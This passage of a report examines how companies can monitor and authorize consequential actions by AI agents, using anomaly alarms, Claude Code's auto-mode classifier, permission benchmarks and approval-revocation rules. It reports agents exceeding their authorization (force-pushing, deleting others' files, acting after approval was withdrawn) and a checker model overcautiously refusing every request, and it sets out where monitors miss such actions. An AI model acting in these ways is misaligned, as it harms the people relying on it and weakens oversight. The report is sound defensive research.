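The researchers choose the threshold using successful runs only. They start with one so high that the alarm almost never fires, then lower it in stages. At each stage, they use set-aside runs to test whether they can rule out, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate above a chosen limit. They keep the last threshold that passes. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only while successful runs continue to look as they did before.

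| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

A company can get this kind of guarantee quickly because it can calibrate on whole runs instead of large transfers. By the rule of three, a 0.1% limit on the false-alarm rate requires about 3,000 acceptable runs, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. If runs average 20 tool calls, the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month and would supply the 3,000 in about nine days.

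But at the 6.6% rate, the company would get about 660 false alarms a month. It would do better to keep the running total in the background and act on it only when an agent is about to take a consequential action. If the 200 consequential actions came from 200 different runs, about 13 acceptable ones would get extra attention each month.

It should also first try a simpler alarm based only on how much text the agent has produced. Kumar and colleagues found that such an alarm caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for CURA on runs outside its calibration data, at similar false-alarm rates.

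CURA was tested on failed tasks, not harmful actions, and on an agent that wasn't trying to avoid the monitor. It did best when the agent struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications but none on media-player and document tasks, because those runs ended quickly and without visible trouble. The PocketOS agent's search for a token could easily have been too short to build up much of a score.

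The calibration also depends on the model. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. Cho and colleagues found that the order of steps was more stable across models. On one set of customer-service tasks, a single map fitted the runs of four different models perfectly. But their predictions of failure still got worse when they trained on one model's runs and tested on another's. After a model update, a company might be able to keep its map of possible steps, but it should recalibrate the alarm.

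### Finding the faulty step

An alarm is more useful when it shows where the run went wrong. At PocketOS, a reviewer who saw the search for credentials could have revoked the token at once, while one who saw only the deletion would have had to trace it back to the token.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model to classify a run as normal or faulty and find the first faulty step. They made their training data by planting an error in a good run and having another model continue from there, which produced 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. Some errors caused the task to fail, some only wasted steps, and in others the agent kept going when it should have stopped, for instance because the task had become impossible. The last kind is the closest to the PocketOS case, where the agent could have reported the mismatched credential and waited.

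Training raised the model's recall from 69% to 82%, and the share of cases in which it identified the exact faulty step from 6% to 54%. When Liu and colleagues excluded one field of work from the training data, the trained model still detected errors in that field about as well as a model that had trained on it, but it located only 38% of them. A company whose tasks differ from the training data will probably have more trouble locating errors than detecting them.

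These were synthetic task errors, and the researchers didn't test whether the model recognizes harmful actions. They plan to use it to return the agent to the step before the error and let it try again. That works for an edited file but not for a sent payment. The model also checks runs at fixed intervals, so an agent could take an irreversible action between two checks. The company could avoid this by adding a check immediately before each action on its list.

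### Reading the model before it acts

A monitor could act earlier still if it could detect a risky tool call while the model was preparing it. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested this on two openly available models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. A simple classifier called a probe then reads the list. For example, one probe estimates the probability that the next step needs a tool as

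*p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*)

where *z* is the list of features, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Another probe predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. It recognized 49 of 69 high-risk calls by GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 by Gemma, and mislabeled about 2% and 3% of the other calls as high risk. But "high risk" here describes the type of tool, because the labels came from keywords for categories such as authentication, outgoing messages and dangerous commands, not from any harm that followed. A gateway could identify the type of tool a moment later from the call itself, so the probe gives a little more warning but doesn't distinguish a legitimate administrator login from a harmful one.

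The probe for needed tools may be more useful because it can detect steps that the agent skips, which don't appear in a log. In a replay of 760 sessions, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it hadn't read the provider's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments.

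This probe is not yet accurate enough to be used to stop an agent. On separate test data, it predicted that a tool was needed in 23% of the steps that didn't need one. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Review after the session

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents on a much larger scale. According to a March 2026 disclosure, its monitor uses its own GPT-5.4 to review the record of each session. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model works toward a hidden goal.

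That is at most about one alert per 20,000 runs, or 200 a month, which a team of people can investigate. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf added that several monitors check every run, including some based on older models. Using different models should reduce the risk that the monitor shares the agent's blind spots.

The number of misses is much harder to judge. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, but it could have missed cases that serious. The lack of such alerts is also weak evidence about agents in other settings. Four months after the disclosure, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

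Reviewing a session after it ends can't stop an irreversible action taken during it. Review can limit how many more decisions the agent makes before someone corrects it, but it can't limit the damage from a single decision. If a monitor had read the PocketOS run five minutes after it ended, the company could have revoked the token and protected its other data, but the volume would already have been gone. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version of OpenAI's monitor could eventually check actions before they happen.

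Stopping an agent too readily can also leave tasks unfinished. When Kumar and colleagues simulated ending every run at the first alarm, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the share of tasks the agent fully solved fell from 80% to 72%. Bringing in a stronger model at the alarm worked better. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, the stronger model stepped in on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. For a consequential action, the equivalent is to pause the agent and get a second opinion instead of canceling its work.

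### When every step looks normal

Suppose a thief alters the account number on a supplier's invoice before it reaches the company. The agent opens the invoice, finds the supplier, confirms that the amount matches the purchase order and pays. It does this in the usual order and at the usual speed. A rule that the payee must match the invoice wouldn't catch the fraud, because the agent pays the account listed on the invoice.

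Kumar and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem in a document-editing task. The agent carried out its plan without irregularities, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, though nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs.

The value of watching earlier steps therefore depends on what share of wrong actions follow unusual steps. If 40% of the company's wrong transfers followed unusual steps, and a monitor caught 42% of those, as CURA did with failed tasks, it would catch about one wrong transfer in six. The 40% is a guess, and the true share could be much lower, since an agent can reach the wrong target through ordinary steps. To catch the altered invoice, someone would have to compare its account number with one the supplier had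 confirmed separately.

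## Checking the action against what was authorized

Nobody at the company agreed to pay the account listed on the altered invoice. A monitor can check directly whether someone with the authority to approve this action on this target has done so.

This test needs no baseline, so the company can apply it to its first large transfer as easily as to its thousandth, and to a new model on its first day. It also addresses the most common cause of harm in Wang and colleagues' collection, an action on the wrong target. It does require a record of what people have permitted, but that record may be just a line in a chat.

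### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the action with a grant, which is a stored record of one permission. For a transfer, the grant could name the agent, the recipient's account, the amount, the person who approved it and an expiry time. Software releases the money only if the grant existed before the transfer and every field matches:

allow = right agent ∧ right account ∧ right amount ∧ not expired ∧ not already used

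European payment law has a rule of this kind. Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/389 covers payments that require strong customer authentication, a stricter identity check. The payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, then generate a code that works only for that combination. Changing either one invalidates the code.

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and no argument from the agent can change it. It makes errors when the grants are missing, out of date or too broad. Someone also has to write each grant before the action, but people usually give agents instructions in ordinary sentences.

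### A model that reads the request

The alternative is to give a second AI model the user's request and the agent's proposed action, and ask whether the request covers the action. *ToolFence* (2026) describes such a judge, which checks each tool call and its details, such as the recipient. Each detail is labeled as coming from the user, a tool or the agent's own model. A recipient must come from the request or from a source that the request named. The judge is instructed to deny any action that serves a goal the user didn't ask for, and to deny when unsure.

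Suppose the finance manager tells an agent to pay the October invoice from Harlow, a printing supplier. The company also records a grant that permits one payment of $48,000 to the account that Harlow confirmed by phone last year. The table shows how each check would probably treat four versions of the payment.

| Transfer the agent proposes | Fixed rules | Model reading the request |
|---|---|---|
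| $48,000 to the confirmed account | Allow | Allow |
| $48,000 to a thief's account, copied from an altered invoice | Block, because the account differs from the grant | Allow, because the manager told the agent to pay the invoice |
| $48,000 to the confirmed account, after the manager writes "hold off until I've called them" | Allow, unless someone also cancels the grant | Block |
| $48,900 to the confirmed account, after the manager writes "add the $900 freight charge" | Block, until someone updates the grant | Allow |

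The rules detect the theft only because the account in the grant came from a source other than the altered invoice. If the company had copied the account from that invoice, the payment would have passed both checks.

The company could require both checks to pass. That would stop the altered invoice and the payment the manager wanted to delay, but someone would have to update the grant before the freight charge could go through. This seems a reasonable amount of work for 20 large transfers a month. Nobody could write a grant for each of the thousands of tool calls a coding agent makes, so developers of coding agents have turned to models.

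### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used check of this second kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a preview in March, and it became the default on most subscription plans in August. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs commands. Users approved 93% of those requests. In a later study, 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

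Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File reads, searches and specific commands the user has approved in advance | Allowed |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | Allowed, because people can review them under version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting another agent | A second model, called the classifier, decides |

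Some users have given Claude Code blanket permission to run any command. Auto mode suspends these permissions because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026.

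| | False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. The reasoning stage reduced that to about 40, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. This is a good tradeoff for everyday coding, because a false alarm on one call in twelve would make the tool too disruptive to use.

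The tradeoff is different for consequential actions. If these rates held for the company's 200 consequential actions a month, the filter alone would raise 17 false alarms and miss 6.6% of overeager actions, while the full classifier would raise about one false alarm and miss 17%. A person can easily review 17 false alarms a month, so the company would do better to send everything the filter flags to a reviewer.

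### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's messages so the agent can't get an action approved by, for example, claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool outputs, where prompt injections usually arrive. A separate scanner checks those outputs for injections before the agent reads them.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool outputs, so if an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this partly because, in its tests, adding the messages and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

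The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions, and explain how to judge what the user wanted. The classifier should treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block that, because the job might belong to someone else. It should also judge an action by its effect, so if an agent writes and runs a script, the classifier has to consider what the script does.

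When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request, so anything it asks for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore compares the task with the user's original request before the second agent starts, while that request is still available. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case a prompt injection redirected it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns control to the user.

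### When vague consent passes for permission

The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the project's saved history. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission.

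Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The same error could happen with payments. A manager who writes "sort out Harlow this week" might want an agent to pay the invoice, dispute it or find out why it is late.

A company can reduce the problem by being strict about what counts as consent. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, which describes auto mode as of late 2026, users must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. The default list of blocked actions now includes production deployments, and the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, whatever the user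 says.

Yang and colleagues found a related error in the checker for OpenAI's Codex, in which limited risk made up for missing authorization. The checker separately rates how well the request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 unauthorized actions low on authorization and medium on risk, yet approved 16 of them. Its written explanations for nearly all 16 described the action as small, limited or reversible. For consequential actions, the company should require authorization regardless of the risk rating.

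### Why one test found 17% and another 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for development and operations work, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves the exact targets, possible damage or level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with an answer key. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%).

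Part of the gap comes from the tiers, because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which were never sent to the classifier. The miss rate was highest, at 93%, on tasks that involved cleaning up stored files. When the command it expected to use was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode is built on the assumption that dangerous actions pass through the command line. In late 2026 it still allowed project edits without review, except edits to certain protected files.

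The classifier did little better on the 160 actions it did see. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so its decisions were almost unrelated to the answer key.

Yang and colleagues' tests, which used the same 128 tasks, show why. For 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions they recorded, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

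The two miss rates therefore measure different abilities. Someone had noticed the violation in each of Anthropic's 52 actions, so the sample could not include unauthorized edits that nobody noticed. AmPermBench mostly measures whether a checker can guess a limit that nobody stated, and a careful human reviewer with the same information would probably fail many of the same cases. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the different workload and do not claim to contradict Anthropic.

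The 81% still matters to a company because vague requests are normal. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested several coding agents on harmless but underspecified operations tasks. When information was missing, the agents usually guessed instead of stopping. Depending on the agent and model, 56% to 68% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

### Stating the limits

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

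| Product | Unauthorized actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas adjusting an alarm's threshold only reduces one kind by increasing the other. The sentence stating the limits helped the checker and also kept the agents within them. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

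Using a more capable model as the checker did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more unauthorized actions with a stronger model from the same developer. In Claude Code, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of tasks, the number of authorized actions blocked rose from 23 to 134, out of 224.

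Extra information about the target helped only after someone had stated the limits. When researchers ran the procedure with nine models, the average miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the models could also read tool outputs. With the limits stated, it was 9% without the outputs and 2% with them. The outputs matter because a command may identify its target only by a number. For example, if users may cancel only their own jobs, a checker can't tell from the command alone whether job 4127 belongs to the user.

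These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. A company would have to work out its own limits, and incomplete or mistaken ones might help much less. But the gain doesn't seem specific to one benchmark. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 12 models that decide whether an agent's action breaks a policy. When the policy came with examples that marked its boundaries, 11 of the 12 went from catching 79–89% of violations to more than 95%, and all 12 raised fewer false alarms.

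A checker's decisions on the same action can also vary between runs. The Claude Code checker judged the same 24 unauthorized actions, with the original requests, three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company that tests a checker should run each case several times.

### Same operation, different permission

A checker could do well on many tests just by recognizing dangerous-looking actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark released in October. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in four situations. The operation is identical in all four, including the amount and recipient, but only two of the situations permit it, so a checker that always allows or always blocks gets exactly half right. For example, a customer-service agent might hold an active delegation to issue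 refunds in one situation, while in another the manager has already withdrawn it.

Three security experts labeled the 200 situations and agreed unanimously on 186. The researchers then tested eight checkers on 160 of the situations, half permitted and half forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, which OpenAI designed to apply a written policy, made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It is a content-safety filter trained to recognize harmful text, and a refund request contains no harmful text even when nobody has authorized it. Jing and colleagues included it as a control to show that this kind of filter can't replace an authorization check.

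The perfect scores fit Yang and colleagues' results. In AuthorizationPairs, the checker receives the policy and the evidence of permission, so it must read them correctly but never has to guess a missing rule.

The study also shows how a broken checker can look safe. In one test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to give its reasons in a fixed format. It stopped all 80 forbidden operations but allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. The software couldn't read most of its answers and treated those as blocks. The model had correctly denied only 22 of the forbidden operations itself. When the researchers forced its output into a valid format, it still stopped all 80 and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. A company that counted only how many forbidden operations were stopped would have rated the two versions equally.

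The researchers tested whether adding a second checker would help, using 1,215 further requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems for writing access rules that software can apply. A request could pass only if both checkers approved it.

| Checkers | Wrong approvals, of 448 forbidden requests | Valid requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
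| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the larger model to the smaller one removed 260 wrong approvals and blocked only 8 valid requests. Adding Safeguard to the larger model removed the one remaining wrong approval but blocked 171 valid requests. Safeguard had made no errors on the first set of cases, but here it often missed indirect permissions, such as a person's permission to view an expense because they submitted it.

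If these rates held at the company, Safeguard would veto about 45 valid consequential actions a month. At the assumed error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would prevent one wrong approval about every 187 years. Real requests are vaguer than these, so the larger model would make more mistakes at the company than it did here. Even so, the company should measure how much a second checker helps before letting it block valid work.

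OpenFGA and Cedar can also decide these requests themselves, and the test used their decisions as the correct answers. If the company can write a permission in such a system, it should let the system decide, and use a model for permissions that exist only in ordinary language.

### When permission changes before the action

Both kinds of check can give an answer that is correct at the time but out of date when the action takes effect. An agent may receive approval on Monday, prepare a deployment and release it on Wednesday, after the approver has changed their mind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security notices about approvals in three agent products, all for faults the vendors have since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with different settings from those the user saw. In the other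 5, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, the contents of a script changed after the user approved it and before it ran.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes. In 18 tasks, the agent had instructions to proceed only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task anyway.

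| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to find out about the change. But even when its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 of 14 tasks without authorization, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 9. Being able to look up the status helped only the agents that did so. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. The company therefore can't rely on the agent to check again.

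The system that carries out the action has to do the final check in the same indivisible step as the action. If it checks and then acts, someone can withdraw permission in between. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) adds that a withdrawn permission and a changed target need separate checks. An approval that nobody has withdrawn can still be out of date if someone has edited the file or invoice it refers to.

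The checks must also all concern the same approval. Suppose the finance manager approves the first version of an invoice. The supplier sends a second version, and the director approves that one but then withdraws the approval. A careless monitor might ask whether any approval is still active, and find the manager's. It might then ask whether any approval matches the current invoice, and find the director's. It would release the payment, although no active approval covers the second version. The correct rule requires a single approval *g* that meets every condition at the moment of payment:

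there is a *g* such that active(*g*) ∧ covers(*g*, payment) ∧ current(*g*)

Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked proof that a system that applies this rule in the same step as the action never carries out an action without a valid approval. The proof assumes that every action passes through the system and that the approval records are accurate. In a test with two software-release tasks, the owner withdrew approval for production without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 published to production in all 12 runs where the release service didn't check the approval, and in none of the 12 where it did. In 11 of the runs with the check, the agent went on to publish to a test environment, for which it had separate approval.

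A transfer is harder because the company keeps the approvals and the bank moves the money. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a single-use reservation for one exact action, which the service that performs the action then uses up. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval. If it lasts for a time τ, and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a five-minute reservation and clocks accurate to within a second, a payment could still go out up to five minutes and two seconds after the reservation was issued, even if a manager had since withdrawn approval. The bank would also have to support such reservations.

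### How fresh an approval must be

An expiry time is the simplest limit on an approval's age, but it may not match the length of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that becomes outdated as work proceeds. An access token may still be valid after its task has ended, or it may expire halfway through. When limits are short, people who must approve the same thing repeatedly stop paying attention or grant broad, permanent permission.

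A company can write more exact limits as formal rules. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it makes a destructive repair, it must have received approval and saved a checkpoint, which is a copy it can return to:

repair now → approval within the last 6 steps ∧ checkpoint within the last 3 steps

The numbers are only illustrations. The monitor counts a step whenever the agent attempts or completes a tool call, so omitting some calls would make an old approval look recent. Counting steps also ignores waiting time. If the agent paused for a weekend, its approval would still count as fresh afterward, even if the invoice had changed on Saturday. For payments, the company should probably set a limit in hours and cancel the approval whenever the invoice, the amount or the account changes.

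Ferrando's monitor ties each approval to one incident and ignores any statement by the agent that it has approval. When Ferrando removed the incident labels in a test, the monitor accepted approval for one incident as permission to report on another.

*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one version of the material, so a new version needs a new approval. Restoring someone's withdrawn permission doesn't make work done under the old permission valid again. Cancelling approvals after irrelevant changes would be tiresome, but in 24 live tests the system allowed publication after all 12 unrelated changes and blocked it after all 12 relevant ones. Two alternatives that applied the same checks had the same results.

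### Authorized but wrong

An authorization check will approve a foolish action if the right person requested it. If the director tells an agent to deploy new software on the busiest shopping day of the year, or to prepay a supplier that is about to go bankrupt, the check is working correctly when it approves the action, because the action is within the request. When Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions from May and June 2026, it scored harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Its headline comparison covered only harm that users hadn't explicitly requested.

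Agents can also exceed their authorization without causing direct harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, at similar rates whether or not direct harm followed. A monitor that looks only for harm would miss many of these cases, and checking only authorization would miss the director's deployment.

An authorized command can also have an effect that nobody wanted. Any reasonable reading of a request to fix a bug permits running the project's tests, but in Wang and colleagues' version of the Replit incident, the agent wiped the live database by running them. The check could have caught this only with information about which database the tests used.

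An authorization check can also be deceived by a fake permission that looks genuine. In one *SudoBench* (2026) task, a user asks an agent to read a memo and complete the items in it, which the agent should do only if the memo is authentic. Without information about the memo's origin, the genuine and fake versions look identical to the model, and ten leading models handled both correctly only 5.8% of the time. When the models received that information and a perfect filter blocked every call they should have refused, the figure rose to 63%. The remaining failures were authorized tasks that the models didn't complete.

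Information about origin doesn't help if a thief deceives the person who gives permission. Suppose a thief posing as Harlow tells the finance manager about a new bank account, and the manager updates Harlow's supplier record. The next grant names the thief's account, the manager approves the payment, and every field of the payment matches the grant. A payment code tied to the amount and payee would also match, because the manager agreed to that payee. The company's last chance to stop the theft was when the account details changed, so that change belongs on its list of consequential actions.

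## Limits, delays and second approvals

When a thief has changed a supplier's bank details and every field of a payment matches its grant, no monitor has the information to tell that payment from legitimate ones. The company can still limit the damage by having a person check every payment of that kind, capping the amount, holding the money for a while or requiring a second approval. All of these measures have drawbacks, so the company needs a way to decide which are worthwhile.

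### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *pLc*, so it is worth doing when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / (*Lc*)

Suppose a wrong transfer would lose $200,000, a reviewer catches 90% of errors and a review costs $50. A review is then worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 50/180,000, or 0.028%. The assumed error rate is 0.1%, so the company should review every transfer of that size and doesn't need an anomaly score to choose among them. Each $50 review prevents $180 in losses on average. A score would save money only if it could identify transfers that were at least 3.6 times safer than average.

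If a wrong transfer would lose $2,000, the threshold rises to 2.8%. Reviewing every transfer would then cost $50 per transfer and save an average of $1.80, so the company does need a good score to choose which ones to review. The detector in the earlier example isn't good enough, because its precision of 1.8% is too low for its alarms to justify a $50 review. Auto mode's measured error rates would imply that one alarm in six is correct, which is well above the threshold.

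The 0.1% error rate is a guess, but the decision to review the largest transfers hardly depends on it. Reviewing them is worth the cost unless fewer than 1 in 3,600 is wrong. By the rule of three, the company would need 10,800 checked transfers without an error to show that the rate is that low, and collecting them would take 45 years.

Reviewers also block some good actions. If they wrongly block a share *f* of them, and each mistake costs *d*, review pays when

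*pLc* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*fd*

If reviewers wrongly block 2% of good transfers and each mistake costs $500, a review costs about $10 more, and the threshold for a $200,000 transfer rises to 0.033%. For an urgent security fix, *d* could be large enough to reverse the decision. The rule is also based on averages, so a company that couldn't survive losing $200,000 should use a lower threshold.

### Caps

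At a 0.1% error rate, a $50 review costs more than it saves on average when the possible loss is below about $56,000. The company could therefore let agents send smaller amounts without review and require a person's approval for anything larger. A higher cap would mean fewer reviews. If 24 of the company's 240 transfers a year exceed $100,000, a person would review only two a month with a cap at that level.

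The company needs a cap on the daily total as well as on single transfers, because an agent with the wrong account number for a supplier could pay 20 small invoices into that account. The daily cap should cover all 50 agents together, since agents that run on one model may make the same mistake on the same day. If the daily cap is $100,000 and someone checks each day's payments before the next day's go out, a repeated error can cost at most $100,000 before anyone can stop it.

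The bank is a better place to enforce the cap than the company's own software, where an agent with an administrator credential might be able to change it. The main drawback comes on busy days, such as the end of a quarter, when legitimate payments exceed the cap and someone has to raise it. If that happens every month, people will probably start raising it without looking at the payments.

### A weekend in February 2016

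In February 2016, thieves used a stolen login at Bangladesh's central bank to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank had an account. Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft for Reuters. The first order arrived shortly before 10 on a Thursday morning in New York, when it was late evening in Dhaka and the Bangladeshi weekend was about to begin. Within about four hours, the thieves had asked for nearly $1 billion.

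The Fed rejected all 35 orders because of formatting errors, and the thieves corrected and resubmitted them. SWIFT, the network that carries such orders between banks, had authenticated them. According to Fortune (2016), the Fed then paid five orders, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for a sanctions review, recognizing them as possible fraud only afterwards. Das and Spicer attribute the hold largely to luck, because the address of a Philippine bank in the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions.

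The Fed did have a baseline for Bangladesh Bank, which had sent it 285 orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day. None of those had been to an individual, while most of the thieves' orders were. But the Fed normally looked for unusual payments a day after the request, which was too late to stop the five it had paid. One payment of $20 million was reversed because of a spelling error. The other four, to accounts in individuals' names, totaled $81 million, and most of that was still missing when Das and Spicer wrote.

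Suppose the Fed had held every payment to an individual until Bangladesh Bank confirmed it. This rule would have delayed none of the 285 earlier orders, but it would have applied to all four payments that made up the loss.

A fixed-length hold might have failed, though. The Fed sent a query about 12 of the orders on Thursday evening, when it was nearly 4 a.m. in Dhaka, and the thieves had disabled the printer that should have printed it. Staff in Dhaka didn't read the Fed's messages until Saturday. They emailed, phoned and faxed New York, but they had found only weekday contacts. The Fed's staff wouldn't have seen a warning until Monday morning, after a 72-hour hold that began on Thursday had run out. The money would have been safe only if the hold had lasted until someone confirmed the payment.

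The company can copy this rule for payments to new or changed accounts. It also needs a contact at each large supplier whom it can reach when payments go out. The Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for account holders after the theft, according to one of Das and Spicer's sources.

### Three more days

UK law now gives banks more time to make such enquiries. A bank normally has to carry out a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, it may take up to 72 hours longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer (DLA Piper, *Payment execution time limits*, 2024). The bank must establish those grounds by the normal deadline and must need the extra time to question the customer or someone else relevant (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). It must also tell the payer about the delay and give a reason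 (Finextra, *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*).

The change was a response to authorised push payment (APP) fraud. As the UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes it (FCA, 2024), the victim approves a payment to an account that seems to belong to a legitimate payee but is really a fraudster's. The altered Harlow invoice fits this description.

These rules apply to payments that already look suspicious. A bank could hardly hold all its customers' payments for three days, but a company can delay its own payments because it decides when to send the instructions. If invoices arrive a month before they are due, a three-day hold on large payments does almost no harm. Payment Systems Regulator research found that UK consumers would accept slightly slower payments if they were safer.

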